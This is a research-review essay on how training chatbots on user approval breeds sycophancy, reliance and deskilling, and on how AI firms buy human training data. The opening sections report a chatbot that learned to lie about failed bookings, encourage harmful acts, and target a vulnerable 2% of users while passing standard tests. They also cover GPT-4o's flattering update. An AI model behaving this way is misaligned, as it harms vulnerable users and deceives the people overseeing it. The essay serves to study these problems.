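| A user feels tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Encouragement | Encourage the user, and even advise on how to do it |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
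| A user is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it, because the simulated experience was pleasant | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The chatbot learned these habits within a few rounds, although they went against its safety training.

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a drug problem probably wouldn't reward it for telling them to take more. So Williams and colleagues divided the users in the first situation into two groups. A small group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged their harmful plans, and the rest rewarded sound advice. When the small group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still advised everyone else properly. It learned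 this even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

Suppose that 98 of 100 users prefer sound advice and the other 2 prefer encouragement, and that each user gives one point for the kind of answer they like and none for the other kind. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 points, one that encourages everyone earns 2, and one that tells the groups apart and gives each what it prefers earns 100. Training would therefore reward telling them apart by two points, provided it can detect so small a gain.

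This kind of targeting is hard to catch. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot that targeted 2% of users, and it scored no differently than before training. The tests didn't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

The researchers also tried two remedies. First they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. The examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the data, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

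The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version worked well everywhere. With the failed bookings, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking at all, which the filter tended to miss. With the users who wanted encouragement, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that the filter let through.

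When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot write private reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning looks like a plan to manipulate people for their own good, though it may not reflect how the model produces its answers. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

This was an early result with small models and simulated users. The researchers gave the users their weaknesses, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward bad advice. It is also weak evidence about slow changes in a person, because the training conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. The chatbot mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had. The closest it came to changing users was with undecided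 ones, whom it often persuaded to do the harmful thing.

Around the time of the experiment with simulated users, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead paid human raters about factual questions and computer code. About five months after that experiment, OpenAI added real users' ratings to the training of ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

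On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several rewards, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

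OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Neither account gives figures or separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode therefore supports the claim that training on approval encourages flattery, but it isn't a controlled test.

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

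Users' approval thus affected the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and again when OpenAI decided whether to release the result. Removing the ratings from training would have eliminated only the first influence. As in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, choosing between versions of a system can favour behaviour that its training reward alone would not.

OpenAI promised, among other things, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do less about flattery they grow to like, as Alice did when her assistant soothed her worries about her diet.

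### Changed opinions

The update was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI didn't say in its accounts whether it changed anybody. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on whether sycophancy affects people.

The researchers first compared 11 chatbots from several companies with human advisers, and found that the chatbots endorsed what users had done 49% more often. They also tested the chatbots on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the chatbots took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

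In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a reply or chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. The table shows how people who received support differed from those who received criticism.

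| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own conflict, in a live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed these results, so telling people that flattery comes from a machine may not protect them from it.

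In the live experiment, though, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study. The study therefore compares a flattering chatbot with a harshly critical one, and doesn't show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. A chatbot that asked careful questions and took no side might have produced results close to those of either group.

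Participants also answered right after the conversation and reported only what they intended to do. Someone who feels sure she was right may still apologise a few days later. Participants changed their opinion of one quarrel, which a person can do without caring less about fairness.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed opinions for much longer. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, who prepared in advance and could earn cash prizes.

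The debaters moved people by about 8 points compared with the control group. In the experiments where the human persuaders were debaters and ordinary people, the AI moved people by about 14 points, and no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it produced. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

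Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and asked them to donate some of it to charity. People who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to professional fundraisers. When participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

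Most of a single conversation's effect on someone's opinion therefore wears off, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily remake a person. But a small effect lasted for months after conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and many people use chatbots every day. Nobody in these experiments repeated the conversation each week, so the results don't show whether repetition would strengthen the effect or only renew it.

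The researchers in these experiments instructed the AI to persuade people of a chosen position. The results therefore show how far a chatbot can move opinions when instructed to, but they don't show that a chatbot rewarded for approval would try to persuade people. Rewarding approval may instead encourage a chatbot to agree with people rather than argue with them, which would tend to harden opinions they already had.

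### Changed reliance

Reliance matters to the fear of cultivation because it can benefit the system's owner even if a user's opinions and values stay the same. In the live-chat experiment reported in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. Nobody checked whether they used it again.

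Longer studies have produced mixed results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a four-week randomised study. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely, but they spent slightly less time with other people and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot. The researchers assigned participants to different ways of using a chatbot but had no group without one, so they acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain the changes in loneliness and social life.

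*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) also followed two groups of people over time. A measure of withdrawal, one sign of dependence, rose by 18% in the first group, while a measure of failing to cut down on AI rose by 18% in the second. If the technology had a single strong effect on dependence, the same measure would probably have risen in both groups. The study also supports earlier findings that using a chatbot for emotional support may improve people's relationships.

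*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial with a comparison group that used no chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the comparison group, researchers could easily have mistaken an ordinary habit for an effect specific to chatbots. But the trial was small, and people assigned to a companion may become less attached than those who seek one out.

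Companies can also encourage reliance directly. The same work cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. A company could arrive at them through training or write them into the product, and it would have the same commercial reason to keep them either way.

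### Changed values

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of real conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs, values and actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used other copies of Claude to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. On a test set, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step severity scale.

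The researchers define a person as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly counted conversations that could have had such an effect. The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, a user looked for confirmation of a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. At 100 million conversations a day, this rate would amount to about 76,000 conversations daily.

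The risk depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways they appeared to regret, often by sending a message Claude had written for them.

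Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in their sample where a user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because they saw each conversation separately and could detect such a judgement only if the user regretted it and said so before the conversation ended. Someone whose values had shifted over a year would probably not regret it, because they would judge the change by their new values.

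Their measure of risk to values records how far people let Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is "toxic" or whether to leave. This is a kind of reliance, not a change in values. A woman may ask a chatbot to judge every quarrel with her husband and still want the same things from a marriage as before. None of these studies measured people's values both before they began using a chatbot and long afterwards.

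### Whether users want to be flattered

Training on user approval would reduce sycophancy if users disliked it. Sharma and colleagues examined whether they do, using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where people had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because regret is one of the signs of these harms. Users therefore penalise harms they notice, and they usually don't notice that they have come to believe something false.

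These ratings make the behaviour of the simulated users more plausible, since some real people do reward answers that may harm them. But they don't show that people liked the answers because of the harmful part. Someone in distress may give a thumbs up because Claude was kind, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a kind answer that was also frank.

The rewards that companies use in training may also be better than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind used to train chatbots, which scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. So the model didn't favour disempowering answers, whereas users' ratings seemed to, but training on its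 scores wouldn't remove them.

Some users want honest answers. After the GPT-4o update, one person complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model gave people absurd, unearned praise, and called this manipulation. This is one anecdote, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the same problem and growing concern among AI experts. A firm whose product flatters too much can lose people's trust, which gives it a commercial reason to stop.

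This pressure works best against flattery that is easy to notice. Users who tried GPT-4o before its release seemed to like it, and public complaints began only after many more people had used it. Milder flattery might never cause a scandal. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the supportive chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the critical one. And if a chatbot encouraged only the most vulnerable 2% of its users, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did, the other 98% would have no reason to complain.

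## Are people already being managed as sources of training data?

People who rate a chatbot's answers give its developer free training data. Developers also copy what people have published online and pay experts to write new material. A company would have a reason to cultivate people for such data only if it were running short and had no cheaper way to get more.

### How much text is left

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 words each in English. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, later updated with figures for 2024, estimated that search engines index about 510 trillion tokens of web text. They thought developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text without a significant loss of quality, but could train on the same text several times. In a summary with the same title, Epoch AI, the research group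 behind the paper, adjusts for both factors and puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years. The paper's median estimate is that developers will be using the whole stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the AI Index Report for 2026 still gives the same range.

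AI companies could run out of public text while plenty of other writing remains. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024 alone, at least 18 times the size of the largest training sets at the time. Much of what people write online is on social media and other platforms. A company short of text would probably gain more by getting access to that text than by persuading people to write more.

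### Can machines supply their own data?

Text written by AI is cheap and unlimited, but training on it carries a risk that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named "model collapse" in 2023. In 2024, they reported in *Nature* that models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse.

*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, illustrates model collapse with an example about hats. Suppose 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has about an 82% chance of containing no red hats, and a model trained on that sample will write only about blue ones. Its writing then dilutes the mentions of red hats online, so the next sample is even less likely to include one. Rare things disappear from the training data first, and they are what a developer would most need people to supply.

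The worst results assume that each model learns only from the previous model's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse doesn't happen if developers keep the original human data and add the artificial data to it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) develops the same point. In a simple case, a developer estimates an average from 1,000 people's answers, uses the estimate to generate 1,000 artificial answers, then estimates again, and so on. The table shows the expected squared error as a multiple of the first estimate's.

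| Round | Using only the newest batch | Using all batches so far | If every batch had come from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

If the developer trains on only the newest batch, each round adds a full unit of error. If the developer keeps everything, the batch added in round k makes up 1/k of the data, so it adds 1/k² to the error. The total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

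As the last column shows, the artificial answers don't make the estimate much worse, but they add no new information about people. Ten batches of answers from real people would have cut the error to a tenth.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, claiming that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and artificial data unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero, and that it is generally worse in bigger models when the artificial data differ greatly from real data. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) emphasises that keeping old data stops the error from growing without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares the error with what the same quantity of real data would have given. The developer who keeps every batch stops the error from growing without limit, but still ends up with a larger error than the same quantity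 of real data would have given.

The dispute continues. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also that some models collapse badly anyway. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, an August 2026 survey, reports that even a small proportion of artificial data can cause collapse, and cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical to keeping models stable. *Position* warns that an earlier result of this kind shows only that a certain share of real data is enough to prevent collapse, not that a smaller share would cause it. All this work favours keeping human data, but it is still unclear how much harm artificial data do once a developer has done so.

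Burden and colleagues compare text from before 2022, when generative AI became widely available, to steel made before the first nuclear explosion in 1945, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments need because it is free of radioactive contamination. This makes old human writing valuable, but a company can keep using it without any further help from the people who wrote it. The company still needs living people to provide information nobody has written down yet and to judge answers that a computer can't check. A program can test code by running it, but it can't test in the same way whether a diagnosis is sound or a contract is wise.

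### What companies pay for

Companies now buy that kind of judgement on a large scale. Mercor, a San Francisco Bay Area start-up valued at $10 billion, finds experts for AI developers, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Doctors write clinical cases and lawyers write legal questions that are hard enough for a model to get wrong, and then they correct its answers. Figures in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* and Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* show that pay varies widely.

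| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors, through Mercor | $110–250 |
| Finance experts, through Mercor | $60–180 |
| Lawyers, through Mercor | $60–150 |
| Graduates with two or three years' experience, through Mercor | $50–60 |
| Average AI trainer, all companies | $31 |
| Simple tasks, all companies | $12–25 |

In October 2026 some recruiters were offering even more, advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But workers don't always get the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that promised Swedish speakers at least €26 an hour for labelling data, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

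Mercor took on over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, now claims a network of more than 100,000. The company says it pays out over $4 million a day. At the average rate on its website, $111 an hour, that buys about 36,000 hours of work, or roughly 20 minutes a day for each person in the network, so most of them must be working occasionally or not at all. Foody also says that AI developers want three to four times as much expertise as Mercor can supply, though he has an interest in saying so. Surge AI, a competitor, claims to have hundreds of thousands of gig workers.

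The work is casual. Applicants for the $50–60 job have a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and take a short paid test. Those who pass become independent contractors for 10 to 20 hours a week, on projects that may end early. Mint reports that Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to criticise the AI when they are being paid for human judgement. Some have been caught doing this.

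An expert is worth paying only while she can still find a model's mistakes. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets an answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. Katie Williams, who earns up to $45 an hour captioning and rating videos for Mercor, jokes with friends that she is training AI to take her job.

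Companies with popular chatbots depend less on hired experts. Burden and colleagues note that millions of users who regularly rate answers can contribute far more than a paid workforce, and that their conversations may also become training data. A newcomer struggles to attract users without a good product, which it needs users to build, so an established company has a strong reason to keep its users. It could do that by serving them well, or by flattering them and encouraging them to rely on its chatbot, as some chatbots already do.

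### People who know they are training an AI

Supplying data can change people even if nobody intends it to. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10. If the other accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to refuse offers below about 30%.

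The researchers recruited 217 people online, and each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from other people. About half the participants learned at the start that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group refused more of the offers of $3 or less, which the study counted as unfair. In a second experiment, with 339 recruits, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI. They refused unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, so self-interest doesn't explain the result. However, participants received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

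*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers invited people back two or three days after a first session of about five minutes, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI went on refusing unfair offers as before. This is good evidence that the change outlasted its cause by a few days in the same game, but not that anyone became stricter about fairness in the rest of their life.

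It is less clear why people did this. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, has suggested that training an AI may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* by having people train an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. Some participants would later make offers to this AI. They would earn more by accepting low offers, which paid them immediately and would teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. Participants generally refused unfair offers anyway, which suggests they acted more on intuition than calculation.

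These experiments come closest to showing that being a source of data changes how people behave, but they don't show cultivation. No company wanted the participants to refuse low offers, and the change made their data less accurate for a developer trying to learn how people ordinarily behave. Lauren Treiman gives the example of drivers who help train a self-driving car. If they drove more carefully than usual, the car might not learn that people in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, and could be more dangerous there.

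AI can also make its own training data worse by influencing people who aren't trying to teach it anything. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of talks and other recordings, in which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that people had begun to use words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve". One of the researchers, Hiromu Yakura, warns that language could lose diversity. Developers, who pay experts to add variety to their training data, would then have less varied human speech to train on.

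### Extraction, labour or exchange

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff treats the collection of personal data as extraction. She calls the data a company gathers beyond what it needs to improve its service "behavioural surplus". The company uses this surplus to make predictions about people and sells the predictions, and she argues that competition to predict behaviour eventually drives companies to modify it. Her account fits a free, ad-funded app better than it fits a lawyer who names her hourly rate. Chatbot ratings fall somewhere between the two. A thumbs-down used to improve the chatbot isn't surplus by her definition, but it could become surplus if the company used it to build something else.

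Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and colleagues argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018) that producing data is work, as do Eric Posner and Weyl in *Radical Markets* (2018). They think a few large companies get data too cheaply because users don't see themselves as workers, and that users should organise and bargain for a share. Mercor's growth supports them in one respect, since companies evidently do pay for data they can't get free. It also shows that scarce experts can command high pay without a union. Lower-paid workers have more need of one. Dagens PS mentions a worker who said a company had closed his account over accusations of cheating, which he denied, and left him unpaid for $3,000 of work.

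Ordinary chatbot users are in a weaker position than either group, because one person's ratings make almost no difference among millions. They could bargain only by withholding their data together. Burden and colleagues suggest a global fund that would collect royalties when developers used uncontaminated human data and would pass some of the money to the main contributors.

These workers could also be seen as simply selling their services. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who has worked through Mercor for a year, says the hourly pay matches his medical salary and that doing it full-time would double his income, so the comparison to livestock seems wrong for him. Others had worse options. Peter Valdes-Dapena lost his job as a motoring journalist in 2024 after more than 20 years and spent months applying for full-time work without success. Several of Williams's co-workers dislike training AI but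 think their prospects elsewhere are limited.

Even a sale that suits both parties can harm other people. A lawyer who teaches a model to draft contracts gets paid for her hours, but the model may then compete with every lawyer who drafts contracts. If she refuses, another lawyer will probably take the work, so refusing protects nobody. This is the best argument for treating data as labour, because the problem affects even well-paid experts and only collective bargaining or regulation could address it.

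### Buying expertise without raising experts

Companies are clearly harvesting data from people and selecting people for the data they can provide. Mercor looks for dermatologists, poets and astronomers because of what they already know, and it tests them before they start. There is much less evidence that Mercor or its clients develop these people's expertise. They buy knowledge that people have already gained from universities, hospitals and long careers, and they let contractors go when the project ends.

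That might change if expertise stayed scarce. Foody expects most jobs to be mostly training AI in ten years, and if he were right, people would have reason to choose their studies with that in mind. But his company would profit from that future, and Grechuk's experience suggests that many experts may run out of things to teach models long before then.

An AI conducts Mercor's first interviews, but the company decides which qualifications to ask for and what to pay, and its clients decide what they want their models to learn. The people who supply the data are dealing with employers, who want it for ordinary commercial reasons and whom courts and legislatures can hold to account.

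## Is AI making people more capable, or only more useful to it?

Companies that train AI mostly buy expertise that people already gained at university and over long careers. But hundreds of millions of people now study or work with chatbots, and this may change what they can do, whether or not any company intends it.

Some skills, such as following an argument or working out a percentage, help a person at work or in a dispute with a landlord, with or without a machine. Others mainly make someone a better operator, checker or trainer of machines, such as knowing how to phrase a request to one particular chatbot or how one company wants its raters to score answers. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask how useful the skill would be if the product closed down.

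Being capable and being useful to AI overlap because checking a machine's work usually takes the same knowledge as doing the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) assessed whether programmers could supervise AI-written code by testing their debugging, code reading and grasp of basic concepts, all of which programmers need anyway. So a company that wanted people who could check AI-written code well would have a reason to want capable programmers.

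People can still become skilled at using AI without becoming good at checking its work. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions with AI, found that developers reported symptoms, explained what they wanted and judged the result, but left most of the diagnosis to the assistant. Sometimes they told it little more than that the program still didn't work. Many also asked the assistant to review its own code, which can leave nobody to catch its mistakes. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help made understanding code more work, because programmers had to manage the AI as well as read the program.

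*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which developers said that with AI they used debuggers less, got into deep concentration less often and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they solved hard problems on their own about as often as before. Finding out whether their ability has changed requires testing them without AI.

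### What people can do once the AI is gone

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a test at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with only their books and notes, some with an ordinary version of GPT-4, and some with a version set up as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with students who had no AI:

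| Version of GPT-4 | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The students with the ordinary chatbot seem to have copied its answers. Gao (2025), in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, points out that the chatbot got about half the problems wrong, and that its errors lowered students' practice scores even when the errors were simple arithmetic mistakes that students should have caught. The same errors had no effect on test scores, which fits with students never having absorbed the solutions. Gao also notes that the researchers gave the tutor version the correct solutions, so better teaching doesn't fully explain its better practice results.

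AI might also cause experienced workers to lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence is a Polish study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced software that helps doctors spot polyps during the examination. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

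Doctors weren't randomly assigned to use the software, so something else may have contributed to the fall. The later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so a change in patients' sex can't explain it. But the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as being surprised that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this to show that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible, though unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

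If the software is always running, a patient might reasonably not care whether the doctor has become worse without it, because the patient still benefits. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors using such software found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. But Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that these trials overstate the benefit, because using the software may make doctors less careful in the unassisted examinations used for comparison.

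Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask GPT-4o for help. That half weren't significantly faster, and they scored an average of 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

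The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people who used AI by how they used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
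| Began by asking questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the best learners may have been more curious to begin with. Even so, those who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had it do everything.

This kind of loss doesn't fit the fear of cultivation very well. The programmers who relied on AI became worse at finding errors in code, the skill a company would most need from someone supervising its AI.

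People may also become less willing to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI for the last three. In the better controlled of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had been given the AI solved 71% of the last problems, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Those who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily people give up when something depends on the result.

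These experiments are short, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to give it. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The gap disappeared when students were supervised, so they hadn't simply become quicker.

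In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Students who would otherwise have got 60% right would get about 53%. The estimate rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers also never saw anyone use a chatbot. But in unsupervised tests the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, and it is hard to think of a change in teaching that would worsen supervised results while greatly improving unsupervised ones.

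### When AI teaches people something

Using AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use an ordinary chatbot, with no special tutoring instructions, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher on one a week later. Students took both tests without AI. Across 14 other studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 58th percentile.

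Their result is easier to reconcile with the ALEKS records than it looks. Most of their students used the full time, and those with AI spent about as long on the assignment as those without, but wrote a little less and read more. A student at home, by contrast, can stop as soon as they have entered the answer.

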